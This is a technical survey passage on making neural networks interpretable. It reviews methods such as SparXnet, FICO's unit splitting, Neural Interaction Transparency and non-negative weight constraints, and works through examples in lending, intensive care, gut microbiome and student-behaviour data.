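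Louizos and colleagues wanted smaller and faster networks, not interpretable ones. In the fully connected layers of their experiments, each gate controls all the weights that leave one input, so the method is a form of feature selection. On images of handwritten digits, it reduced a network with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 219 pixels and hidden layers of 214 and 100 units, with a test error of 1.4%. Each remaining unit in the first hidden layer still has a weight on all 219 pixels. Gates can also control individual weights, as in *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024). But the penalty still sums over all the gates, whereas capping a unit's inputs requires counting that unit's gates separately.

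### One input per unit

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, push each unit towards a single input without any penalty. Their network, SparXnet, computes

F(x) = b + Σₖ θₖ fₖ(Σᵤ Wₖᵤxᵤ),

where k runs over K units and u over the inputs. Each fₖ is a small network of its own, with one number going in and one coming out, so a reader can plot it as a curve. The weights Wₖᵤ come from a *softmax*:

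Wₖᵤ = exp(wₖᵤ/τ) / Σᵥ exp(wₖᵥ/τ).

The weights of a unit are therefore positive and add up to 1, so training can't scale them all down. The temperature τ controls how evenly a unit spreads its weight. For three inputs with w equal to 1, 2 and 1, the softmax gives weights of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 at τ = 10. The middle weight rises to 0.58 at τ = 1 and 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. Ledent and Liu start with a high temperature, so that a unit doesn't settle on the wrong input early, and lower it to 1% of its initial value over 2,000 iterations. The unwanted weights get close to zero but never reach it. In a test with one real input and two of pure noise, the real input ended with a weight of 0.9999995.

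The "guarantee" in the title concerns prediction. According to the proof in the longer version, *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees* (2025), the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best achievable loss grows roughly as

K L² log(d) / ε²,

apart from further logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of available inputs and L is the steepest slope that the curves may have. Thousands of irrelevant inputs thus cost little extra data. But the proof covers every network whose units have positive weights adding up to at most 1, including networks in which each unit averages all the inputs. It gives no assurance that the units will settle on single inputs, let alone the right ones. It also assumes that training finds the best fit to the data.

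The evidence for correct selection comes from simulations. In the simplest, the outcome depended on one input through x² + 2 sin(x) + 3, and SparXnet had a single unit. With five noise inputs added, its mean squared error was 0.005, compared with 0.12 for a linear lasso and 0.42 for a dense network, whose results varied widely between runs. SparXnet selected the right input every time, helped by having as many units as there were true inputs. In a harder test, the outcome depended on five of ten inputs. With eight units, SparXnet found slightly fewer of the five than the lasso did, which Ledent and Liu attribute to several units selecting the same input.

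On real data, they compared six methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four of the methods are shown here:

| Task | SparXnet | Dense network | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.854 | 0.924 |
| Breast cancer | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Loan default | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
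| Customer churn | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Heart disease | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Reoffending | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

SparXnet comes fourth on heart disease in Ledent and Liu's results, although they write that it is among the top three on all six data sets. It beats the dense network on five of the six, but logistic regression, which is even simpler and easier to interpret, beats SparXnet on four.

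For the loan data, Ledent and Liu also show that a model with six units selected five different inputs: the loan's grade, its purpose, its size relative to income, the borrower's income and, in two units, the interest rate. The longer version describes the interest rate and income as the most notable, whereas the conference version names age, length of employment and the loan's size relative to income. Both versions report an AUC of 0.82 for this model. They also concede that the softmax does not always select a single input, and a unit that mixes several is harder to interpret.

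With a limit of one input per unit, the network can only add up separate curves, one for each input, even when the softmax works perfectly. It could not represent the anion-gap unit, which outputs the excess of a three-input sum over 12, because whether a patient's chloride affects that excess depends on the sodium and bicarbonate.

### Splitting units with too many inputs

FICO, an American company that sells credit scores and fraud-detection software, usually allows two inputs per unit. Its method, which Zoldi and Rahman (2021), in *System and Method for Generating Explainable Latent Features of Machine Learning Models*, set out as a patent, starts with a dense network and repeatedly splits the units that are too complex:

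1. Train the dense network, with an L1 penalty that brings most of the hidden units' incoming weights close to zero.
2. Keep every hidden unit that has at most N inputs left. N is normally 2, because people struggle to picture more than two dimensions.
3. For each unit with more inputs, record its output on every training example. Then train a new, smaller network to predict that output from the unit's own inputs, again with an L1 penalty.
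4. Treat the hidden units of the new network in the same way, and continue until none has more than N inputs.

Zoldi and Rahman (2019), in *Deep But Explainable*, illustrate the procedure with mortgage applications, using six inputs and three hidden units. After the penalty, one unit depends only on the percentage of the applicant's credit accounts that were never delinquent. A second combines the number of debts of $500 or more in collection with the total mortgage balance. The third has four inputs: the percentage never delinquent, the number of accounts ever 60 days overdue, the number of revolving accounts with a balance of $500 or more, and the total number of accounts. For an applicant with values of 77.8%, 0, 3 and 9, this unit outputs 0.41, which becomes the target for the new network.

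In the new network, one unit combines the percentage never delinquent with the number of accounts 60 days overdue, and another is still too complex. Splitting the second unit gives one unit for the percentage never delinquent and the revolving balances, and another for the number of accounts. Five units now connect directly to the inputs, each to at most two.

The original four-input unit still exists, but one layer higher, where it combines the outputs of its parts. A person can describe each part in a phrase but has to work out what the combination does. The parts also only approximate the original unit, and a stronger penalty makes them simpler but may make the approximation worse.

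In the vendor's patent, Zoldi and Rahman claim that the simplified units involve no perceptible loss of predictive power, but they give no figures. They also concede that simplifying a network can blur distinctions between small groups of customers. To address this, they propose sorting the training records by which hidden units the records activate in the dense network, and training a separate simplified network for each resulting group, which leaves an analyst with several sets of units to learn.

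The 2019 slides claim an improvement of about 15% in the KS statistic over a traditional scorecard on a portfolio of home-equity loans. This statistic compares how a score is distributed among good and bad borrowers. But the slide on the method gives this figure for the dense network, before any unit is split. For the FICO Score itself, the claimed gain is below 2%, and the larger benefit is a model that takes 40 hours to build instead of 800. FICO's *Trusted AI* similarly claims that neural networks match or beat the most carefully built scorecards. FICO's *Deep Dive* explains that customers can also add the two-input units to an ordinary scorecard as new variables, without using the network itself.

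A decision can be hard to explain even when each unit has only two inputs, because dozens of units may contribute to one score. American and European rules require lenders to give rejected applicants an explanation, and FICO uses at most three or four reasons. Nalborski (2025), in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, therefore limits how many units contribute to each decision. A unit's contribution is its output times its outgoing weight. For each example, training ranks the contributions by absolute size and reinforces the largest three or four, so that the rest matter less. Zoldi and Nalborski, in an abstract with the same title, say the aim is to prevent decisions that depend on many hidden units working together.

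An illustration in the slides has six contributions: 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1. Only the three largest in absolute value are given as reasons. These add up to 0.3, but all six add up to −0.3, so the stated reasons would suggest the wrong sign. The method works only to the extent that it makes the other contributions small, and Nalborski doesn't report how small they become or how much accuracy is lost.

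Nalborski also argues for the two-input limit on practical grounds. If each input can push a unit down, push it up or do neither, a two-input unit has nine possible states. A person can write a reason for each, such as many collections and a short credit history. A six-input unit has 729 states, which is too many to write out by hand.

### Mixing in the second layer

A limit on the inputs of first-layer units does not restrict how later layers combine them. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, tested what happens there with the function

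y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. So do x₃ and x₄, but neither pair changes the other's effect. Under Tsang and colleagues' definitions, a hidden unit captures a set of inputs if paths of nonzero weights lead from each input to the unit and from the unit to the output. The unit entangles two interactions if the set it captures contains both and is larger than either. Here, a unit entangles the two pairs if it captures all four inputs.

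Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 examples, with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and used a third each for training, validation and testing. The networks had four inputs, four hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and one output. They ran ten trials and chose the strength of the L1 or L2 penalty on the validation data. After training, they set all weights below a cut-off to zero and counted the units that mixed the two pairs, leaving out units that had captured neither. They repeated this for a wide range of cut-offs.

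With either penalty, the first layer largely kept the pairs apart. In the second layer, nearly every unit that had captured a pair mixed it with the other pair, at every cut-off. Even the first-layer separation may be hard to repeat on data with more inputs and fewer examples, since this test had 10,000 training examples for only four inputs. In Feng and Simon's simulation with 50 inputs and 2,000 examples, the first-layer units had dozens of inputs each.

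Chance alone could produce much of the mixing. Suppose half of the first-layer units serve each pair, and a second-layer unit has active connections to five of them, chosen at random. The probability that all five serve the same pair is only 1 in 16. An L1 penalty reduces the number of connections, but it doesn't particularly favor connections to units that serve the same pair.

Entangling in this sense need not make predictions worse. The definition counts paths and ignores what a unit does with its inputs, so it includes units that only add the two pairs together and pass on the sum, which may be exactly what the output needs. But entangling makes the network harder to interpret, because no one could tell from the second layer's weights that the true relationship has two separate parts.

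### Separate blocks

Tsang and colleagues' remedy, Neural Interaction Transparency, divides the network into blocks above the first layer. Each block has its own hidden units in every layer and no connections to other blocks, and the network's output is the sum of the blocks' outputs. If no block receives more than two inputs, the network can't model interactions among more than two, however many layers it has.

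To limit the inputs of a block, they use Louizos and colleagues' gates, but all the first-layer units in a block share one gate for each input. With 20 blocks and 40 inputs, there are 800 gates. Closing one removes an input from a block completely. If Gᵢⱼ is the gate between block i and input j, the number of inputs that block i uses is approximately

kᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ.

The regulariser, which replaces the usual penalty, is

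max(maxᵢ kᵢ − K, 0) + (λ/B′) Σᵢ kᵢ,

where K is the cap and B′ is the number of blocks with at least one open gate. The first term applies only while the largest block exceeds the cap. The second is proportional to the average number of inputs per active block, and favours blocks smaller than the cap allows. For example, if three blocks have four, two and no open gates and K is 2, the first term is 2 and the second is 3λ.

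Training has two phases. In the first, the regulariser closes gates until no block exceeds the cap and the size of the largest block has stabilised. In the second, the gates stay fixed and the network trains on the prediction loss alone, so no penalty shrinks the final weights. Tsang and colleagues reset the weights between the phases in case the first has left them in a poor local minimum.

In the same kind of ten-trial experiment on the test function, this kept the pairs apart at every cut-off, with a typical error of 0.0013, similar to the dense network's. Tsang and colleagues then tried it on four real data sets, using 20 blocks and several caps. The table gives the error in standard deviations of the outcome for house prices and bicycle rentals (lower is better), and the AUC for the other two (higher is better).

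| Task | Inputs | One curve per input | Blocks, smallest cap tried | Blocks, largest cap tried | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error) | 8 | 0.506 | 0.448 (K = 2) | 0.43 (K = 4) | 0.445 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 15 | 0.55 | 0.31 (K = 2) | 0.240 (K = 4) | 0.22 |
| Return to intensive care (AUC) | 40 | 0.75 | 0.76 (K = 2) | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.771 |
| Cat or deer in a photograph (AUC) | 3,072 | 0.829 | 0.849 (K = 10) | 0.860 (K = 20) | 0.860 |

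For house prices and intensive care, blocks of two inputs are about as good as a dense network. Bicycle rentals need larger blocks, and one chart cannot show the effect of four inputs. The image result is of little use to a reader because the inputs are pixels.

With a cap of two, the whole intensive-care model fits on one page as six curves and four heat maps, each showing a block's output for the possible values of its inputs. A person interprets each block as a whole rather than its weights, because the units inside it are as opaque as in any network. One heat map shows the chance of readmission falling as a score for the risk of death rises. Tsang and colleagues found the same pattern in the raw records. A plausible reason is that patients who die cannot be readmitted. If so, the block describes the data correctly but would mislead anyone who took a lower chance of readmission as a sign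 of better health.

The blocks are not guaranteed to find the true interactions. Several blocks may learn the same interaction, or one block may learn part of what another has learned, and someone then has to combine them. The first phase of training takes longer with more inputs or blocks, and finding the best cap requires retraining the network for each candidate.

Tsang and colleagues also tried a version without blocks, putting a gate on every connection in every layer. They multiply the layers' gate matrices together, and a nonzero entry in the product means that at least one open path connects an input to a unit in the last hidden layer. The regulariser acts on the number of inputs that reach each unit, found by counting these entries. The error was 0.43 on house prices, with at most three inputs reaching any last-layer unit, and 0.26 on bicycle rentals, with at most six. The networks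 were smaller than those with blocks, and nobody had to choose the number of blocks beforehand.

### One curve for each weighted sum

A network can keep its units separate without limiting each one to a fixed number of inputs. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, designed such a network at the American bank Wells Fargo. It computes

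f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁·x) + … + γₖhₖ(βₖ·x).

Each first-layer unit calculates a weighted sum of the inputs, β·x, without a nonlinear function. That sum passes through the unit's own small network h, which turns one number into another, and the output adds up the results. A reader sees a list of weights and a curve for each unit. An L1 penalty on the β's keeps the lists short, and an L1 penalty on the γ's switches off unneeded units. SparXnet has nearly the same structure but uses a softmax instead of the penalty on the β's.

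When the true relationship has this form, the network can recover it. In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of a linear function of x₁, a quadratic function of x₂ and a cubic function of x₃, while x₄ and x₅ were noise. Three of the five units each learned one of these functions from the correct input, and the penalty switched off the other two units.

An interaction takes more work to recognise. Another simulation contained the product x₃x₄, which no single unit of this kind can compute. The network used two units and an algebraic identity:

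x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)².

Its mean squared error was 0.0028, close to the minimum of 0.0025 set by the noise. But a reader who looks at the two units separately sees a quadratic curve of a sum and another of a difference, and has to notice that together they make a product. Plotting one input at a time doesn't help, because x₃ has no effect when x₄ is held at zero. Vaughan and colleagues also give a general version of the identity in which x₃ and x₄ can have different weights, so infinitely many pairs of units can represent the same product.

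In Vaughan and colleagues' last example, the outcome is exp(x₁) · sin(x₂), and there is no reason to expect the network to find that formula. It approximated the function with two curves, one a function of −0.43x₁ + 0.33x₂ and the other of 0.46x₁ + 0.34x₂. Its error was 0.0122, of which 0.01 was unavoidable. Vaughan and colleagues call this network explainable but low in "recoverability" because the two curves show exactly how it makes its predictions but not how the data arose. They add that in practice a user never knows whether the curves also show how the data arose.

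Their penalty also leaves the scaling loophole open, because it covers the β's and γ's but not the small networks between them. In the simulations, the method still produced short lists of inputs.

The simplest way to prevent mixing in later layers is to use only one hidden layer, so that each unit feeds directly into the output. Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* that a ReLU network of this kind is an additive index model with piecewise linear curves. Such networks often need a great many units to predict well, however, and the team found wide ones hard to train directly. Their method trains several narrow networks on different subsets of the data, then combines all the hidden units in one linear model, with a penalty to remove some of them.

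### Groups chosen by hand

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, choose the supports by hand instead of learning them in training. Their data are about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, each described by 23 features, that FICO released for a public competition. They divided the features into ten "subscales" of one to four features each, based on the features' descriptions. The subscale for the length of an applicant's credit history, for instance, contains the months since the oldest account opened, the months since the newest one opened and the average age of the accounts.

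The model has one unit for each subscale. It first splits each feature into ranges, such as an average account age of 48 months or less, and gives each range a number of points. A unit adds up the points in its group and converts the total into a probability:

rₖ = sigmoid(bₖ + points from the features in group k).

The output combines the ten units in the same way:

r = sigmoid(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀).

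Chen and colleagues restrict the signs of the weights so that the predicted risk never falls when a known risk factor gets worse. They object that lenders could not use the Wells Fargo network because it has no such restriction.

They first train each unit on its own to predict whether the applicant will default, then fit the weights that combine the units. Each unit's output is therefore an estimate of the risk of default from one aspect of the applicant's record, a meaning that an ordinary hidden unit lacks. A person can trace a prediction down through the layers. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the largest contributions come from the delinquency unit (1.973) and the credit-history unit (1.947), and the points within each unit show which features matter most.

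Across ten test splits, the model's accuracy was 73.8% and its AUC 0.806. A dense network of the same depth reached 73.1% and 0.800 with the same ranges as inputs, but only 68.4% and 0.750 with the original numbers. So most of the improvement comes from splitting the features into ranges, and removing most of the connections does no measurable harm. A model with no subscales, which adds up the points for all 23 features, did about as well, at 73.6% and 0.805. Accuracy therefore does little to show whether Chen and colleagues chose the right groups.

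## Non-negative weights, which make each unit a sum of a few inputs

Restricting the signs of the weights, as Chen and colleagues do in their lending model, can also make hidden units easier to interpret. Even a unit with few inputs is confusing if some weights are positive and others negative, because the inputs can cancel out. If two inputs measure nearly the same quantity and have weights of 5 and −4, they act together like one input with a weight of 1, although both weights look important.

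Cancellation also happens between layers. If one linear unit computes sodium plus glucose, another computes sodium plus urea, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the result is glucose minus urea. Sodium has active connections to both units but doesn't affect the result. *Towards Better Understanding of Data* (Zurada, 2014) gives such cancellations as one reason networks with even a single hidden layer are hard to understand.

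If all the weights are zero or positive, the inputs of a unit can only add up, and no later layer can subtract one unit from another. A person can trace any path of active connections knowing that raising the input never lowers the output. The biases can still be negative, which sets a threshold that the sum has to pass before a ReLU unit activates. Without such thresholds, a ReLU network with positive inputs would be linear.

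### How clamping produces zeros

The simplest way to keep weights non-negative is to *clamp* them, which means resetting every negative weight to zero after each training step:

w → max(0, w − ηg),

where g is the slope of the loss and η the step size. A weight at zero stays there as long as raising it would not reduce the loss. Soft thresholding holds a weight at zero when the slope is small in either direction, whereas clamping blocks one direction completely and leaves the other free. It therefore produces zeros without a penalty that shrinks the remaining weights.

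A weight that clamping leaves at zero shows only that the input has no useful positive contribution to make, and the input may still be relevant. For example, let the outcome be 2x₁ − x₂, where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Unconstrained training finds the weights 2 and −1. With clamping, the second weight ends at zero, and the first falls to 1.5 because x₁ is correlated with x₂ and its weight absorbs part of x₂'s negative effect. A quarter of the outcome's variance remains unexplained.

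Non-negativity also limits how units can mix. In the earlier example, two linear units each add up their own pair of four inputs. Suppose each unit feeds its own output. Mixing the units without changing the network's output means multiplying the first layer by a matrix R and the second by R⁻¹. In this example, the new weights are non-negative only if both R and R⁻¹ are, which requires R to have exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The units can therefore only be reordered or rescaled. Rescaling by a positive number changes no signs, so it doesn't weaken this constraint the way it weakens an L1 penalty.

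But if one output adds the two units together, the non-negativity constraint still permits a single unit that sums all four inputs. It also permits a unit that averages fifty inputs. Clamping removes some connections, but getting units with only a few inputs usually also requires a penalty or some form of pruning.

### Strokes and word lists

In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) start from the idea that people can understand a complex structure if they can relate it to simpler concepts. Decision trees and rule learners are readable but form no concepts between the inputs and the decision, while neural networks form intermediate representations that are hard to understand. They argue that non-negative weights make these representations easier to interpret, using Reuters news articles sorted by topic and images of handwritten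 digits.

According to *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2016), the hidden units in that work picked out characteristic parts of digits and groups of related words. Accuracy fell slightly, and the method was hard to extend to many layers because training began from random weights. *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* (Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor, 2024) cites the same work as evidence that networks can become more transparent without losing much predictive power.

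Hosseini-Asl and colleagues train *autoencoders*, networks that learn to reproduce their input from the outputs of a hidden layer. They add the squares of the negative weights to the loss instead of clamping them, without penalizing positive ones. They trained 196 hidden units on digit images and displayed each unit's weights as a picture, which makes the units easier to interpret even though pixels have no meaningful names. The pictures show strokes and dots, and are sparser than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The reconstruction error was also lower, at 1.9 instead of 7.5. However, the ordinary autoencoder had an L2 penalty on all its weights, so some of the reduction in error may come from no longer shrinking the positive ones.

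A squared penalty leaves many small negative weights, just as an L2 penalty leaves small weights of both signs. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, therefore added an L1 penalty on the negative weights. They used two such layers as the first layers of a classifier, then trained the whole network on labelled images. It recognised 97.4% of digits, compared with 97.7% for a classifier that started from ordinary sparse autoencoders. On photographs of toys, the figures were 81.2% and 81.4%.

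This small loss of accuracy can be misleading if the final training relaxes the constraint. In Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' version, the penalty covers only the output layer during that stage, so the hidden weights can become negative again.

Ayinde and Zurada also follow an image of a "2" through a small network that classifies the digits 1, 2 and 6. The output scores for these digits are 53.16, 61.07 and 55.39, which a softmax turns into a probability of 99.6% for "2". The wrong digits also get high scores because, with mostly non-negative weights, a unit can hardly lower a digit's score. The decision depends on the difference of 5.68 between the scores for "2" and "6". Explaining it requires comparing what each unit adds to the two scores, which is the kind of subtraction that non-negative weights were meant to avoid.

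The news articles raise a similar difficulty. Ayinde and Zurada's network has 200 words as inputs, hidden layers of ten and five units, and ten topics as outputs. They describe each unit in the first layer by the ten words with the strongest weights. The topics "earn" (company earnings) and "acq" (acquisitions) both depend mainly on the same two units in the second layer, and through them on the same three word lists. A weaker contribution from another list separates the topics. Ayinde and Zurada also describe the third list both as one of the triggers for "earn" and as the least relevant list. A person can interpret each word list, but the lists explain little about how the network distinguishes the two topics.

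### From gut microbes to metabolites

Inputs in biological data have names, such as the gut bacteria that *Deep in the Bowel* (Le, Quinn and colleagues, 2020) uses to predict *metabolites*, the chemicals that these bacteria produce and consume. The data came from a study by Franzosa and colleagues of 164 patients with inflammatory bowel disease and 56 healthy people. That study had tested bacteria and metabolites in pairs and found a significant association in only 6% of the pairs. Pairwise tests miss the joint effect of several bacteria, which a hidden unit could capture.

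Le and colleagues' network has one hidden layer of 70 tanh units between the bacteria and the metabolites. They tried more layers, but those networks overfitted. One version uses bacterial species and 1,692 clusters of metabolites. The other adds up the species in each of 51 genera (groups of related species) and sorts the metabolites into classes. The paper gives 191 species and 143 classes, but its connection counts are only correct with 143 species and 191 classes, so they probably switched the two numbers.

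They remove most of the connections before the main training:

1. Start with the dense network and calculate the slope of the loss for every connection, using all the training data.
2. Rank the connections by the absolute size of their slopes.
3. Keep the highest-ranked connections and delete the rest. The number to keep is set so that the network has about as many connections as the sparse linear models it competes with.
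4. Train the remaining connections. In the non-negative version, clamp them at every step.

As written, the clamping rule covers every parameter, including the biases.

This screening is fast, but it makes the supports depend on the initial weights. For the connection from microbe i to unit k, the slope is proportional to

Σₙ xᵢₙ sₖₙ (Σₘ vₘₖ eₘₙ),

if we leave out the output layer's nonlinear function. Here n runs over people and m over metabolites, e is the prediction error, v is the unit's outgoing weight, and s is the slope of the unit's tanh. Before training, the v's are random. Each unit therefore tends to keep the microbes that vary most closely with a random mixture of metabolite errors. Training can later drop some of these microbes but can't add any that the screening removed.

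The results for species were as follows. The lasso here is a linear model with direct connections from species to metabolites.

| Model | Correlation with measured metabolites | Connections from species | Connections to metabolites | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.70 | 6,143 (direct) | – | 0.50 |
| Lasso, non-negative | 0.70 | 4,417 (direct) | – | 0.52 |
| Dense network | 0.74 | 10,010 | 118,440 | – |
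| Screened network | 0.74 | 2,216 | 4,284 | 0.79 |
| Screened and clamped network | 0.74 | 1,522 | 2,568 | 0.63 |

Screening removed 95% of the connections, and clamping removed 37% of the rest, with no loss of accuracy. Le and colleagues suggest that units compete for influence when their weights can't be negative. They describe each clamped unit as a simple sum of just a few elements, but at the species level a unit still has 22 species on average. The description better fits the genus-level network, where clamping reduced the average from eight genera per unit to five. The correlation at the genus level was 0.63 for the dense network, 0.67 after screening and 0.66 after clamping.

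The correlations are inflated because they cover only the ten best-predicted metabolites. Each of the five test sets contains about 44 people. If the ten are the best of 1,692 in each test set, random predictions would give an average correlation of about 0.4. The comparison between models is more informative, and the network beats the lasso by 0.04.

The *stability index* measures how consistently models learn the same connections when the training data change. Le and colleagues split the people into five groups and train five models, leaving out a different group each time. They write each model's connections as ones and zeros, calculate the correlation between every pair of models, and take the average. If two networks have the same number of connections, an index of 0.79 means that about 80% of one network's connections also appear in the other, and an index of 0.63 means that about 64%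 do.

Le and colleagues write that sparsity and non-negative weights together improve stability. The clamped network is more stable than the lasso, but clamping lowered the network's index from 0.79 to 0.63 for species and from 0.80 to 0.66 for genera. In the lasso, clamping raised the index slightly. The network's drop may occur because the screened networks all begin from similar weights, but clamping then deletes connections depending on how each training run goes.

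Even these figures come from a setup that favours agreement between the models. Le and colleagues used the first model to initialise the other four, so that a unit called V5 in one would correspond to V5 in the next, and any two training sets share three-quarters of their people. Training each model from its own random weights would be a harder test. If the other four models started from the first model's trained weights, those weights had already been fitted to people in their test sets, which could also raise the accuracy.

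### What the hidden units predicted

Le and colleagues then tested whether the 70 units of the clamped genus-level network carry medical information, even though they had trained the network without diagnoses. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the units' outputs and compared it with forests trained directly on the bacteria or the metabolites. The table gives the average AUC over 25 random splits.

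| Prediction | Bacteria | Hidden units | Metabolites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease or healthy | 0.944 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Ulcerative colitis or healthy | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.930 |
| Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| Antibiotics | 0.822 | 0.866 | 0.811 |
| Immunosuppressants | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.682 |
| Mesalamine (an anti-inflammatory drug) | 0.582 | 0.646 | 0.956 |
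| Steroids | 0.693 | 0.670 | 0.739 |

The hidden units predict four of the seven outcomes better than the bacteria do and three worse, mostly by small margins. They preserve most of the medical information in the bacteria, and for antibiotics they make it easier to use. But they recover little of the metabolites' information about colitis and mesalamine. The 25 splits also differ from the split used to train the network, so its training data included some test patients' metabolites, though no diagnoses. Le and colleagues did not include units with randomly chosen inputs in the comparison, and such units might have predicted these outcomes equally well.

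Le and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each layer is related to age, diagnosis, drug use and a marker of inflammation. These factors explained 26.9% of the variation in the hidden units, compared with 12% for the bacteria and 23.6% for the metabolites. They conclude that the hidden layer filters out noise. The hidden units that varied most between people and had the largest total weights were also associated with the disease.

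Some individual units fit earlier research. *Fusobacterium*, which earlier studies found in patients with the disease, feeds unit V61, which strongly predicts bile acids and related chemicals. *Ruminococcus*, which is less common in patients, feeds six units that predict several plant-derived compounds more common in healthy guts. These are the two clearest matches among the six genera that Le and colleagues compared with the literature. For two others, *Clostridium* and *Lactobacillus*, the data contradicted the literature even before any network was used.

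In their diagram of the network, bacteria common in healthy guts predict metabolites common in healthy guts, and bacteria rare there predict metabolites rare there. The constraint partly forces this pattern, because bacteria also consume metabolites, and a network with only non-negative weights can't connect a bacterium to a metabolite that it reduces.

### Why every unit depends on every microbe

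The inputs to this network are not amounts of bacteria. Sequencing measures only proportions, so Le and colleagues take the logarithm of each microbe's share and subtract the average of these logarithms in the same sample. If m is that average, the input for microbe i is log xᵢ − m. Before the bias and the tanh, a unit computes

Σ wᵢ(log xᵢ − m) = Σ wᵢ log xᵢ − (Σ wᵢ)m.

The average m includes every microbe, even those not connected to the unit. It cancels out only if the unit's weights add up to zero. For example, weights of 1 and −1 give log x₁ − log x₂, which depends on only two microbes. Non-negative weights can't add up to zero unless they are all zero, so in Le and colleagues' network every unit with a nonzero weight depends on all the microbes.

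Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on each of five genera out of 51. In terms of the original logarithms, the weights are 0.902 on each of those five and −0.098 on each of the other 46. The negative weights are small, but together they exactly balance the positive ones. The unit therefore compares its five genera with the whole community, although its list of connections looks like a simple sum. For inputs of this kind, non-negative weights conflict with the small supports they are meant to make readable.

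This could affect the medical results. If ten genera outside the unit's support fall to a thousandth of their former level, m drops by 1.35 and the unit's sum rises by 6.8, as much as if all five genera in the support became about 4.5 times as abundant. Patients with inflammatory bowel disease have fewer kinds of gut bacteria, and antibiotics kill bacteria, so some units may detect the disease or antibiotics because many other genera have disappeared. Le and colleagues enlarge this effect by replacing zeros with very small numbers, whose logarithms are strongly negative. They didn't test whether any units detect disease or antibiotics this way.

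Adding logarithms also differs from adding amounts, because it is equivalent to multiplying the original shares. Doubling the share of a rare genus changes the unit's value as much as doubling that of a common genus with the same weight. The unit therefore doesn't measure the total quantity of its bacteria, although the term "additive combination" might suggest that it does.

### Patterns in students' behaviour

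A non-negative unit can have an exact meaning when its inputs are yes-or-no. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) describes a network that detects students "gaming the system", for example by guessing repeatedly or extracting answers from the hints. The data come from 59 students who used algebra software for a school year. An expert labelled 10,397 short sequences of their actions, 6.8% of them as gaming.

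The network takes five actions at a time as input, each described by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the student asked for help or entered an answer similar to the last one. The constrained layer is convolutional rather than dense. Each of its 2,048 units takes three consecutive actions as input and applies the same weights at every position in the sequence.

To push the weights towards 0 or 1, Pinto and Paquette add

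Σ |w² − w|

to the loss. A weight of 0 or 1 costs nothing, a weight of 0.5 costs 0.25, and a weight of −1 costs 2. Another penalty applies when a unit has too many positive weights for one action. Two more discourage combinations that can't occur, such as a request for help that is also a wrong answer.

The output layer has no learned weights. It divides each unit's sum by the total of that unit's weights, so the result is 1 only when every feature with a weight of 1 is present. A steep function then maps values near 1 to a match and lower values to a non-match, and one matching unit is enough to flag the student. Each unit therefore acts as a list of features joined by "and", and these lists account for every decision the network makes.

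Training was difficult because near-binary weights and a steep function together left almost no gradient. Pinto and Paquette restarted it 50 times, replacing empty and inaccurate units but keeping the better ones. They then removed duplicates and patterns that a more general one already covered, which left 210, and used the validation data to choose the best 132.

They compared these with 13 patterns that researchers had written after interviewing an expert. They measured agreement with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the test data, the network scored 0.319 and the expert patterns 0.330. Of the sequences the network flagged, 32% were gaming, and it found 42% of all the gaming. The corresponding figures for the expert patterns were 31% and 53%.

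The network learned none of the expert's patterns, and only three pairs of learned and expert patterns were close. The learned patterns contain 12 features on average, even though one penalty was meant to keep that number low. The expert patterns that cover three actions average 4.9. Pinto and Paquette suggest that the constraints may have been too strict and trapped training in poor solutions.

Pinto and Paquette's explanations are faithful by construction, but it's less clear how easy they are to understand. Twelve features are more than the eight weights that people struggled with in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, although a list of yes-or-no features is simpler than a list of weights. Pinto and Paquette planned to ask people to predict the network's decisions and say what would change them, but had not yet done so.

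### What sums cannot express

The anion gap falls when chloride rises, so a network with only non-negative weights can't compute it from the raw blood results. Ratios have the same problem, because a/b falls when b rises. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, log a − log b, which still needs a negative weight.

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that if a network has non-negative weights and activation functions that never fall as their input rises, such as ReLU or tanh, its output can't decrease unless one of its inputs does. This is true of each weighted sum, and it remains true after adding a bias and applying the activation function, so it holds for any number of layers.

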